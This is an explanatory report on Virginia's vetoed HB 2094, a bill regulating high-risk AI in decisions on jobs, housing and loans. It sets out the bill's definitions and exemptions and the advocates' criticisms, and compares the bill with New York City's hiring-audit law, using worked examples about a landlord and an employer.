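# What consumer, privacy and civil-rights advocates said about Virginia's HB 2094

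## The bill and the groups that took a position

House Bill 2094 (HB 2094) was a proposed Virginia law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Delegates in January 2025. The bill aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems, mostly by requiring companies to describe their systems, assess the risks and tell people when AI contributed to a decision about them. Both chambers of the legislature passed it by narrow margins, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. If he had signed it, Virginia would have become the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia*.

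Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, as did several groups that campaign for AI regulation. Consumer Reports (2025) asked state senators to vote no unless they strengthened the text, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) did the same in a joint letter. Lobbyists call this position "oppose unless amended", meaning that a group supports a bill's aim but wants it defeated unless legislators make specific changes. In *Victory in Virginia* (2025), by contrast, the Transparency Coalition welcomed the bill's passage.

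### What the bill would have required

The enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers passed and sent to the governor, is the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025). It defines a *developer* as a business that builds a high-risk AI system, or deliberately makes substantial changes to one, and makes it available to companies or consumers in Virginia. A *deployer* is a business that uses such a system to make a consequential decision in the state, and one company can be both. For example, a firm that writes tenant-screening software is a developer, and a property company that uses the software to screen applicants is a deployer.

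A *consequential decision* is one with a material legal effect, or a similarly significant one, on whether a consumer is granted employment, housing, education, health care, insurance, financial and lending services, legal services, marital status, or release from prison or court supervision. An AI system is *high-risk* if its specific intended purpose is to make such a decision on its own or to be a "substantial factor" in one. Critics directed much of their criticism at the definition of *high-risk*.

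The bill defines *algorithmic discrimination* as using an AI system in a way that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on people because of a protected characteristic. Differential treatment means handling people differently because of the characteristic, while differential impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. Protected characteristics include race, sex, age, disability, religion, reproductive health, genetic information and limited proficiency in English. The definition excludes a company testing its own system for bias, a company widening its pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and private clubs. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 2094*, Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research argued that the diversity exclusion itself permits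 discrimination.

The bill would have given both developers and deployers a duty of care to consumers, requiring them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable discrimination. The more concrete duties are easiest to follow in the tenant-screening case, assuming the software counts as high-risk.

Before supplying the software, the vendor would have had to give the property company a statement of its intended uses and documentation covering its known limitations, the foreseeable risks of discrimination, how the vendor had evaluated it and reduced those risks, and how to use and monitor it. This material would have had to be good enough for the property company to carry out its own impact assessment. After a substantial modification, the vendor would have had 90 days to update its disclosures. Vendors of high-risk generative systems that produce synthetic images, audio or video would also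 have had to make that output identifiable, with exceptions such as plain text and light editing.

The property company needed its own risk management policy, naming the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The policy had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The company also had to complete an impact assessment before first using the software, and another before relying on a significant update. Each assessment had to cover the software's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the monitoring in place, and an analysis of whether the software was valid and reliable. The company had to keep the records, including the raw data behind the evaluation, for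 at least three years after it stopped using the software.

Next came the applicant. No later than the moment the company used the system to interact with her, it had to give her a notice explaining what the system was for, what decision was at stake, which personal characteristics the software measured and how, why those characteristics were relevant, and what part humans played. (The drafting slipped here. Read literally, the clause obliges the deployer to announce that *the deployer* is interacting with an AI system.)

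If the company turned her down, she might then have had three further rights:

- an explanation of the main reasons, including how far the AI system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from;
- a chance to correct inaccurate personal data;
- an appeal, with human review where "technically reasonable and practicable".

These rights applied only when the adverse decision drew on personal data beyond what the applicant had supplied directly. An applicant whom the software rejected based only on her answers to the company's form would have received the decision, but she would have had no right to the reasons or to an appeal. A deployer could also refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's "best interest", an exception the critics wanted to delete.

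Some summaries written at the time understated the bill's transparency requirements. Caitlin Andrews, in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, wrote that the bill did not require public disclosures. The enrolled text requires each deployer to make "clear and readily available" a statement summarising how it manages the risk of discrimination. However, it does not specify who must have access to the statement, and the summary could contain very little detail. The bill was to take effect on 1 July 2026, and only the state attorney general could have enforced it.

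### Passage and veto

Two bill-tracking pages, FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) and Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), give the same sequence of events.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Maldonado prefiles the bill | |
| 27 January | House technology committee approves a substitute text | 12–10 |
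| 31 January | House Appropriations Committee approves a different substitute | 12–10 |
| 4 February | House passes the bill | 51–47 |
| 12 February | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee approves a new substitute | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| 14 February | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee approves the bill | 9–4 |
| 19 February | Senate passes its substitute | 21–19 |
| 20 February | House agrees to the Senate's text | 52–46 |
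| 24 March | Youngkin vetoes the bill | |
| 2 April | House sustains the veto | |

The margin barely changed between the two House votes, with only one delegate, N. Baxter Ennis, switching from no to yes. Press accounts of the final passage can be misleading. Andrews gave the House tally as 51 to 47, which was the result of the earlier vote on 4 February.

A substitute replaces the whole text of a bill, so a criticism of HB 2094 from January may concern different wording from one made in late February. The relevant version is the Senate committee's substitute of 12 February, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025). Its definitions and duties for developers match those of the enrolled bill, and neither tracker lists any later amendment. At that day's committee meeting, Maldonado called the text a compromise more than a year in the making. She told the senators that every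 stakeholder who had approached them had got something into the bill and had failed to get something else. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee they supported the amended version.

Youngkin did not. In the veto message, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto*, he called the bill a "burdensome" regulatory framework.

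### The critics and the supporter

Consumer Reports, a non-profit best known for testing and rating products, also lobbies for consumer protection laws. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst there, signed its letter of 11 February to the Senate General Laws and Technology Committee. The committee approved its substitute on 12 February, and the letter does not identify the draft that Gedye had read. However, the passages that Consumer Reports quoted and objected to, including "specifically intended", "principal basis" and the "best interest" exception, all appear in the enrolled bill, so the committee's changes did not remove them.

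EPIC is a non-profit that works on privacy and open government, and the CFA is a consumer advocacy organisation. Kara Williams, a law fellow at EPIC, and Ben Winters, the CFA's director of AI and privacy, wrote jointly to all Virginia senators on 16 February. The committee's substitute was four days old by then, so their letter appears to address the text that became final. It listed eight changes and urged senators to vote against the bill if those changes were not made. EPIC also testified against the bill. On 21 February, the day after the House's final vote, it published a statement on the finished text, *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025).

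None of these groups objected to the idea of the law. Consumer Reports wrote on its web page about the bill that it "wholeheartedly supports the intent", and EPIC and the CFA also "wholeheartedly" supported the goal of protecting Virginians from harmful AI decisions. In the warmer of the two letters, Gedye thanked Maldonado for her leadership, called the right to appeal an important provision, and wrote that the notices and explanations would give Virginians "meaningful transparency" if legislators first closed the other loopholes. Otherwise, a landlord could decide that the law did not apply to its software, and the notice requirements would be of little use to the tenant.

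The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that works on AI policy, supported the bill from the House stage onward. It filed two comments with the Virginia House of Delegates, one of which cited the bill's "strong protections against discrimination". Jai Jaisimha testified for the group before various committees in support of Maldonado's AI bills. After the legislature approved the bill, the coalition published a post on 20 February that treated the final text as a win. The coalition and EPIC reached opposite conclusions about the final bill within a day of each other.

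Shortly before the Senate vote, Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor advocates flag Virginia AI bill* reported that labour and disability advocates also thought the bill too weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, and two disability rights groups had warned that companies could sidestep the rules "because of numerous loopholes and exemptions". Disability rights is a branch of civil rights, so at least some civil-rights advocates criticised the bill.

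The detailed arguments against the text came from Consumer Reports, EPIC and the CFA, so they are most safely credited to consumer and privacy advocates, not to civil-rights organisations in general. The ACLU of Virginia, the NAACP's Virginia conference, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the Legal Aid Justice Center and the unions do not appear on the Virginia House of Delegates' page of public comments, but their absence is not evidence that they supported or opposed the bill. Apart from the Transparency Coalition, the commenters there were trade associations and free-market groups, including the Electronic Transactions Association, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute.

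### The evidence of need

Only Consumer Reports argued at any length for having a law. Its letter to senators, written by Gedye, cited three examples of faulty tools and one survey.

Two of the examples come from hiring. A résumé-screening program identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance. An automated interview assessment gave high marks for English proficiency to someone who answered every question in German. The third example was an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which its maker had sold widely to hospitals. Independent researchers found it far less accurate than the company claimed and only slightly better than a coin toss.

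These cases do not all support the same conclusion. The résumé program comes closest to discrimination, since a preference for men's names and one school sport could easily favour some groups over others. The English test and the sepsis algorithm did not work, a kind of failure that HB 2094 addressed only indirectly, through the validity analysis in the deployer's impact assessment. The hiring examples were not new, as Gedye took them from press articles published in 2018 and 2021. None of the three cases came from Virginia, and three anecdotes cannot show how common such failures are.

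In May 2024, NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,022 US adults for Consumer Reports. Respondents rated how they felt about AI and algorithms in situations such as banks making underwriting decisions, landlords screening tenants and hospitals making diagnoses. A majority was uncomfortable with each one. The survey measured public unease across the country, but it included no question about HB 2094, and people who are uncomfortable with a practice might want a ban, a disclosure rule or just a better product.

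On an unfavourable reading, HB 2094 would not have covered any of the three tools that Gedye cited in asking senators to repair it. The enrolled text exempts health care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA when an AI system generates a recommendation that a clinician must act on, which is roughly how a hospital uses a sepsis alert. Its definition of "consumer" also excludes anyone acting in an employment context, which may or may not include a job applicant.

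## Which AI systems and people the bill would have covered

Almost all the duties in HB 2094 applied only to high-risk systems, so a company whose software fell outside that definition could ignore nearly the whole bill. The critics expected companies to find this easy. Consumer Reports gave the fullest version of the argument in its letter to senators:

1. Whether the rules apply depends on what a tool is for and how much its output counts in a decision, and the company is the one that describes both.
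2. A company that decides it is outside the rules owes nobody a notice, an explanation or an impact assessment.
3. Without those documents, an enforcer has little chance of noticing that the company was wrong.

EPIC made the same point more briefly, predicting that companies would "self-select out" of the bill. The second step follows from the bill's text, but the other two depend on how the definitions work and on what the attorney general could learn by other means.

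### "Specifically intended", "substantial factor" and "principal basis"

The Virginia General Assembly's enrolled text requires a high-risk system to be "specifically intended" for its part in a consequential decision, but does not specify whose intention counts. Consumer Reports took it to be the developer's, and warned that a vendor could avoid coverage simply by marketing its product as "assisting" in decisions. On that reading, a property company could let the software reject prospective tenants automatically, and the software would still not be high-risk because its developer had intended it as an aid. A general-purpose chatbot would fall even further outside the definition, since nobody designed it to screen tenants.

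A court might instead have considered the deployer's intention. The bill gives this reading some support, because it requires a deployer that updates a system to record whether its intended uses differ from the developer's.

A factor is a *substantial factor* if an AI system generates it, it can alter the outcome, and it "uses the principal basis" for the decision. The last phrase is garbled, but the next sentence of the definition makes it clear enough that the company has to use the AI output *as* the principal basis.

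Under the bill, an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision when it is used to decide without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or without "meaningful consideration by a human". This differs from the ordinary meaning, the main reason for a decision, because it depends on human involvement and not on how much weight the output carries. A score could determine the outcome of nine decisions in ten and still not be the principal basis, provided that a person gave it meaningful consideration each time.

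Colorado's law was broader than Virginia's bill. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon explained in *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* that an AI output was a substantial factor in Colorado if it "assists in" a decision and could change the result. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, also described Virginia's threshold as higher.

The definitions are also circular. A principal basis must be the output of a *high-risk* system, but a system can qualify as high-risk under the substantial-factor test only if there is a principal basis. A court would probably have ignored the word "high-risk" to make sense of this.

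### The landlord's list

Suppose 80 people apply to the property company for ten apartments. The software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and lists the top ten. An employee looks at the list for two minutes and clicks "approve", and nobody opens the other 70 files.

Granting or refusing housing is a consequential decision under the bill. The applicant's score can change that decision, and it comes from an AI system if the software uses machine learning. A points formula that someone wrote by hand would be outside the bill. The applicant counts as a consumer only if she already lives in Virginia, so the bill's definition would exclude her if she were moving there from Maryland.

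The employee's two minutes are the hard part of this example, because the company would say that a human reviewed the list. The best reply to the critics is that clicking "approve" may be a kind of review but is hardly "meaningful consideration", especially for the 70 people whose files the employee never opened. None of the critics' letters discusses the phrase "meaningful consideration".

The word "or" makes it unclear whether the bill would have covered the company. Deciding without review or meaningful consideration could mean that *either* is missing, in which case the bill would cover decisions that someone merely rubber-stamped. It could also mean that *both* are missing, in which case a token review would be enough to avoid coverage. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant, but both readings do that here. A decision that nobody reviewed also received no meaningful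 consideration, so the first reading makes the words about review redundant, and the second makes the words about meaningful consideration redundant.

The bill's closing section, a better guide, would have required courts to interpret consumer protections "broadly" and exemptions "narrowly". That favours the first reading, so a Virginia court could well have decided that rubber-stamping did not put a company outside the law.

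That would not have solved the problem of intention. If the vendor's manual tells customers to weigh every score carefully, the vendor intended meaningful consideration, even if one employee is careless. The reply to the critics is much stronger if the property company's plans count, because a company that gives one person two minutes for 80 applicants can hardly say it intended careful thought.

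The attorney general would also have needed "reasonable cause to believe" that a company was breaking the law before issuing a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. Consumer Reports called enforcement "exceedingly difficult" but did not say it was impossible. A rejected applicant who had received no notice might not have known that the software existed, so the reasonable cause would have had to come from a former employee, a journalist or the vendor's own advertising.

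### The four carve-outs

Even a system that met the definition could drop out again. The bill excludes any system "intended to" do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect decision-making patterns, or departures from earlier patterns;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision.

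Consumer Reports wanted all four deleted but argued in detail only against the first. The bill did not define "narrow procedural task", so it was unclear whether scoring résumés or housing applications would qualify.

The fourth carve-out looks more dangerous in the landlord's case. The company could say that the employee makes the assessment and the software only prepares for it, which is true of almost any scoring tool when a person acts last. The company could also use the second carve-out if an employee drafts a rough shortlist and the software then re-ranks it. The third is less of a threat because it most naturally covers tools that check whether one member of staff rejects far more people than the others do.

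A company could not have relied on these arguments with confidence. A tool that effectively picks ten people out of 80 does more than preparatory work, and a court told to read exemptions narrowly might have ruled that way. However, the bill required a company to prove that it qualified for an exemption only under the separate section on exemptions. The four carve-outs are in the definitions, so the attorney general might have had to prove that they did not apply.

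Consumer Reports also argued that the carve-out for narrow procedural tasks was unnecessary because the bill already exempted the technologies that perform them, such as spreadsheets, databases and spell-checkers. This argument is only partly convincing, because none of the 19 entries on the list of exempt technologies clearly covers software that checks whether an applicant has attached all her payslips. The carve-out could sensibly protect that kind of software.

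### The wording that Consumer Reports proposed

Consumer Reports proposed new definitions of "high-risk" system and "substantial factor". A high-risk system would be one that, "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision. A substantial factor would be an AI output that "assists in making" the decision and can alter its outcome. The second definition would have matched Colorado's.

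Under this wording, the test is what the software does in use, not what the vendor intended. The landlord's software is high-risk because its score helps decide who gets an apartment and can change the outcome, however long the employee spends on the list. With the carve-outs also removed, the company cannot claim an exemption by calling the scoring preparatory. It must give the applicant a notice, and the vendor must give the company documentation for the software.

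The drawback of the replacement wording is its breadth. Software that reads income figures from payslips also assists in the decision, and a misread figure could lead a landlord to reject someone, so the payslip reader would probably need an impact assessment too. The enrolled text also gave companies a reason to have people think about each case, since doing so took them outside the rules. Under the replacement, landlords would have had the same paperwork whether or not they did this. How much that incentive mattered depends on how many companies would have changed their practices and how many would just have described them differently. The critics thought this was already clear from New York City's experience.

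### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

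In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices of 391 employers to see how the law was working. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, in October and November 2023.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
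| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample leaned towards professional jobs, because most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These numbers are low, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the audit on an obscure page of its website. It might also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law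 did not apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Consumer Reports used this evidence more carefully than EPIC did. It told senators that the researchers had found very low "affirmative compliance" and had attributed it in part to the definition. That is close to the paper, although the paper offered the definition only as a potential explanation. Consumer Reports credited the study to Cornell and did not mention its own role, though *New Research*, its earlier article on the study, lists it among the three organisations that carried it out. EPIC wrote of companies' "noncompliance" in New York, which the study could not establish.

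HB 2094 was in one respect easier to escape than New York's law. A New York employer is covered if the score outweighs every other criterion, even when a manager thinks hard about it, whereas meaningful consideration would have taken a Virginia company outside the rules. But New York employers also had a reason to withhold their results that Virginia companies would mostly have lacked. A published audit that shows one group doing much worse than another is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and HB 2094 did not require companies to publish their impact assessments. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the New York audits that the researchers found fell below 0.8, the usual warning line for discrimination, and auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Some New York employers may therefore have disclosed nothing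 because they feared lawsuits, and the law's definition may have had little to do with it.

Later evidence points to weak enforcement as another cause. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Wright and colleagues had known of no complaints under the law, possibly because candidates did not realise a tool had assessed them. Misdirected hotline calls are another possible explanation, and both may be true.

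The Comptroller cannot learn from reviewing published audits how many employers wrongly thought themselves exempt, because those employers published nothing. The city has agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate, which might help show how many there were. By November 2026, the responsible department had a new commissioner and more money and staff, and WilmerHale was advising companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to list the hiring tools they use. Public audits remained scarce at least until recently. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, which were all they knew of as of early November 2024.

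New York's experience supports the critics' claim that outsiders cannot check a law's scope when it depends on a company's internal habits better than it supports their forecast of low compliance. A team of 155 people could not tell who was breaking the law there. Wright and colleagues proposed covering any tool that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An outsider could often check whether a tool does this from the vendor's website. Their proposal is cleaner than the wording Consumer Reports sent to Virginia, which would still have required someone to show that the output assisted in a decision.

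### Job applicants and employees

A separate dispute was over which people the bill covered. It protects "consumers", defined as Virginia residents who act "only in an individual or household context". The definition excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context", even though the bill's list of consequential decisions includes "access to employment".

EPIC described the definition of "consumer" as excluding workers, and EPIC and the CFA asked senators to delete the exclusion. Ogletree Deakins reconciled the two passages by distinguishing applicants from employees. A job applicant is acting for herself, not on behalf of a business, so she is still a consumer. Once she is hired, she is in an employment context when software tracks her hours or scores her productivity, and she might lose the bill's protection.

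This is the better reading of the text, because if applicants were not consumers, the words "access to employment" would apply to almost nothing. Most of EPIC's complaint still holds under this reading, because EPIC wrote of "workers", and the bill would have excluded people already in a job. It is less clear whether the bill would have covered an employee applying for a promotion, since she is seeking a job while acting as an employee. Local Law 144 expressly covers promotions.

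The words "commercial context" received less attention. They would probably have excluded a self-employed plumber applying for a business loan, even if the bank's software would have counted as high-risk when he applied for a mortgage.

### Insurers, hospitals and government

EPIC also objected that the bill exempted "entire industries, like insurers and health care providers". Most of the exemptions came with conditions, some much stricter than others.

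| Exempt | Condition in the enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Insurers | "regulated and supervised by the State Corporation Commission" or a similar federal body, and open to examination under rules on unfair discrimination or on high-risk AI |
| Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders | "subject to the jurisdiction of any state or federal regulator" under published guidance or rules that apply to high-risk AI |
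| Health care bodies covered by HIPAA, the federal privacy law | the AI makes recommendations that a provider must "take action to implement", or serves an administrative, security, quality or internal improvement function |
| Telehealth providers | none |
| Systems acquired by or for federal agencies | exempt unless used for "a decision concerning employment or housing" |

EPIC was right in practice about insurers. The bill listed insurance among its consequential decisions, but few insurers would have had to follow it. The State Corporation Commission regulates insurance in Virginia, and ordinary rules against unfair discrimination satisfy the condition for exemption, even if they don't mention AI. Customers of exempt insurers would have kept their existing protection against discrimination but would not have gained the bill's new notices and explanations.

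The condition for exempting banks is somewhat stricter, because the guidance must apply to high-risk AI. The bill's text requires only that a regulator have jurisdiction over them under such guidance, whereas Ogletree Deakins suggested that financial institutions might be exempt if they *adhere* to their own AI standards.

Ogletree Deakins called the health care exemption partial, which is correct for organizations covered by HIPAA. The bill would still have applied to a hospital whose software refused treatment with no clinician involved, unless the hospital could describe the refusal as administrative. The telehealth clause is much broader. Read literally, it exempts anyone who "facilitates or engages in" remote care, so a hospital that offers video appointments might have claimed exemption for everything else it does. Consumer Reports asked why HIPAA should matter, since it "serves a different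 purpose than this bill".

Consumer Reports also questioned the federal exemption but did not mention the exception for jobs and housing. The definition of "person" left a larger gap. Only a person can be a deployer, and the definition excludes "any government or political subdivision". The bill would therefore have placed no duties on the public bodies that usually make parole and probation decisions, even though it lists these as consequential decisions. It might also not have covered a vendor that sold only to those bodies, because it defines a developer as someone who supplies deployers or consumers.

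Another exemption could have affected the landlord. The bill would not have restricted a company's ability to "take steps at the request of a consumer prior to entering into a contract". Shook, Hardy & Bacon listed a similar clause, on products and services that a consumer requests, among Virginia's additions to the Colorado model. Someone who applies for an apartment has made a request, and screening her is a step before a contract. If that were enough to qualify, the exemption would cover most of what the bill regulated, since nearly all loans and leases begin with a request. The attorney general would have had good grounds to disagree, because giving an applicant a notice does not restrict the company's ability to screen her, and the company would have had to prove that the exemption applied.

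## The discrimination standard and how it would have been enforced

HB 2094 gave companies a duty of care, but Consumer Reports, EPIC and the CFA wanted a ban on algorithmic discrimination instead. Under a ban, a company breaks the law whenever its software discriminates, even if it tried hard to prevent this. A company violates a duty of care only by taking too little care, so it can comply even if its software discriminates. It can also violate the duty before its software harms anyone.

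Consumer Reports told senators that the bill gave developers only documentation duties. The enrolled bill also gives them a duty of care, added by amendment, but only for risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems.

### How the two presumptions fit together

If a company had complied with its section of the bill, the court would have had to presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. This rebuttable presumption would have applied in any case the attorney general brought under the bill.

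Taken literally, the presumption clause is circular, because each section includes the duty of care itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon asked why a company would need the presumption in Colorado's similar clause if it had already shown reasonable care. A Virginia court would probably have read the clause as requiring compliance with the other duties, such as the impact assessment and the notices.

A second presumption made some of those duties easier to meet. It applied to systems that conform to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), or to another recognised framework. The two presumptions would have worked together like this:

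1. The company shows that it follows a recognised standard.
2. The court presumes that the company has met the bill's related requirements.
3. If the company has also met the remaining requirements, the court presumes that it used reasonable care.

None of these steps depends on the software's actual results. But the second presumption would not have excused a company from sending an applicant her notice, because following a risk management standard does not show whether she received it.

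The bill was also loosely drafted. A deployer could base its risk policy on a lesser-known framework only if that framework was at least as stringent as the bill, but the presumption had no such condition and covered companies that followed only "parts" of a framework. A deployer could also reuse an impact assessment done for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition praised this provision for reducing redundant paperwork.

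Under an earlier draft, the Virginia General Assembly's House committee text of 27 January, a deployer would have received the presumption of reasonable care only if an independent auditor from a list kept by the attorney general had also completed bias and governance audits. The House rejected that text on 3 February in favour of another committee's, according to VPAP's bill-tracking page, *HB2094* (2025). The enrolled bill has no audit condition.

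### A hiring tool with complete paperwork

An employer in Richmond receives 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and lets software choose whom to interview. The software picks 40 men and 20 women. It marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, which are more common among the women and have no bearing on the job. The vendor has supplied every required document. The employer has a policy based on NIST's framework, a finished impact assessment and a notice for each applicant.

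Women advanced at half the rate of men, well below the usual warning line of 80% of the men's rate. Under federal employment law, an employer can be liable for a result like this, even if its paperwork is complete, unless it can justify the practice as necessary for the job.

Under HB 2094, the attorney general would have had to overcome a presumption in the employer's favour and prove that the employer failed to take reasonable care. This would have been fairly easy if the employer had done nothing about a gap between men's and women's results that the vendor's documents reported, because those documents would have been the attorney general's best evidence. If nobody had compared the results by sex, the case would have been harder, although the attorney general could still have argued that penalising career gaps is an obvious risk to women.

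The bill did not clearly require anyone to make that comparison. The validity analysis in the impact assessment might not have revealed the gap, because a tool can predict performance fairly well overall and still disadvantage one group. The House committee's January text had required deployers to keep the raw data from "disparate impact testing", which checks for such gaps. The enrolled bill refers instead to data on "performance and known limitations".

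Consumer Reports asked senators to make developers test for disparate impact before selling a product, and to bar sales if the tests revealed unjustified disparities. In the Richmond case, testing might have helped more than any change to the presumption, because the tests would have produced the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

The presumption may have mattered less than the critics thought, because whoever brings a civil case normally has to prove it, and the attorney general would have had to show a lack of care anyway. Without the presumption, however, a lopsided result and no sign of testing might have been enough to make the employer explain itself. EPIC overstated the protection when it wrote that companies could "avoid liability for discriminating" by meeting the documentation requirements. The documents would have helped companies in the attorney general's cases under HB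 2094, but not in a lawsuit under an older law.

### The three objections from Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports objected first that a duty of care implies that algorithmic discrimination is "somehow less harmful or less important" than other kinds. The bill's definition is a good reason to doubt this, because it covers only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. Another law must already forbid the discrimination, so it would have been illegal for the Richmond employer whether or not HB 2094 passed. The bill would have added a duty to look for problems in advance.

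This reply is weaker for software vendors, because discrimination laws mainly target employers, landlords and lenders, and it is less clear when they apply to a company that only sells the tool. Consumer Reports also wanted to ban developers from selling discriminatory products, which might have been a substantial change.

The next objection was that the bill would conflict with employment law. A court might find that the Richmond employer complied with HB 2094 but violated employment law, which Consumer Reports thought would complicate cases and confuse juries. Both findings could be correct, because HB 2094 concerns the care the employer took, while employment law concerns the results.

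The Virginia General Assembly's enrolled text also addresses the overlap. Under its final clause, compliance would not "relieve a person from liability" under causes of action (legal grounds for suing) that existed before 1 July 2026, or "preempt, limit, or displace" them. The clause does not cover causes of action created later. The employer's lawyer could still have shown the jury its NIST paperwork, so some confusion might have remained, but the paperwork would not have been a defence. The clause was already in the House committee's text on 27 January, but Consumer Reports' letter to senators two weeks later does not discuss it.

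Consumer Reports feared that rulings under HB 2094 could "bleed into" the interpretation of older civil-rights statutes and weaken them, though it gave no example of this happening elsewhere. The bill's clause preserving people's grounds for suing only partly addresses this concern, because judges could still apply reasoning from HB 2094 cases when interpreting the older statutes.

The word "unlawful" makes this objection somewhat stronger. To decide whether the Richmond result was algorithmic discrimination, a court would first have had to decide whether it was unlawful under another statute. Cases about AI could therefore have produced new interpretations of the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main civil-rights law. The risk was real but speculative, because those interpretations might have been narrow or generous.

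If senators would not replace the duty of care with a ban, Consumer Reports asked them to drop only the presumption. It argued that the duty could then become more demanding as testing got easier and cheaper. This is the more persuasive proposal. Companies would still have had a reason to complete the paperwork, because the bill required it and penalised those that did not do it. They would have lost some predictability, particularly small firms that cannot easily judge what a court will consider reasonable. The proposal did not mention the presumption for following standards, which would have remained unless senators removed it too.

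### What a rejected applicant could have done

The Richmond employer sent a notice to one of the 80 women whom the software rejected, but the bill may not have required one. A deployer would have owed a notice when it used a system "to interact with a consumer", and software that scores résumés in the background does not interact with applicants. Consumer Reports raised this problem with the example of a landlord and proposed following Colorado, which required notice whenever a company used a high-risk system to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one. The enrolled bill kept the original wording, although a court told to read consumer protections broadly might have interpreted "interact" to include background scoring.

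Under HB 2094, a job applicant would have had no right to an explanation, a correction or an appeal unless the employer used data beyond her résumé, such as a work history from a data broker.

The introduced bill and the House committee's January text gave these rights after every adverse decision. The limit appears in the Senate committee draft of 12 February 2025, the day after Consumer Reports sent its letter. EPIC and the CFA did not list it among the eight changes they requested on 16 February. The limit probably mattered more than the "best interest" exception to appeals, because many hiring tools work mainly from what applicants submit.

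Suppose the broker's file wrongly shows a two-year career gap. The employer's explanation would have had to identify the source of its data, so she could have found the mistake. Her right to correct it would have come through Virginia's existing privacy law, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon pointed out that the right would have applied only where that law already did.

She could then have appealed, but the bill set no deadline for deciding the appeal and did not require the employer to keep the job open, so even a successful appeal might have come too late.

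The employer could also have refused the appeal on the ground that it was not in her "best interest". The bill's only example is a delay that might endanger the consumer's life or safety, but the word "including" allows other reasons. Consumer Reports argued that consumers are better judges of their own interests and can choose not to appeal. This is convincing for jobs and housing, where it is hard to see how an appeal could endanger an applicant. Legislators could have limited the exception to emergencies, when a quick decision may matter more than an appeal.

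### What the attorney general could have done

A complaint from the applicant might have given the attorney general the reasonable cause needed to issue a civil investigative demand. The office could also have required the employer to hand over its impact assessment, risk policy and records if they were relevant to an investigation. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, Colorado's attorney general could request such documents without an active investigation or any suspicion. The firm described Virginia's limit as ending "fishing expeditions".

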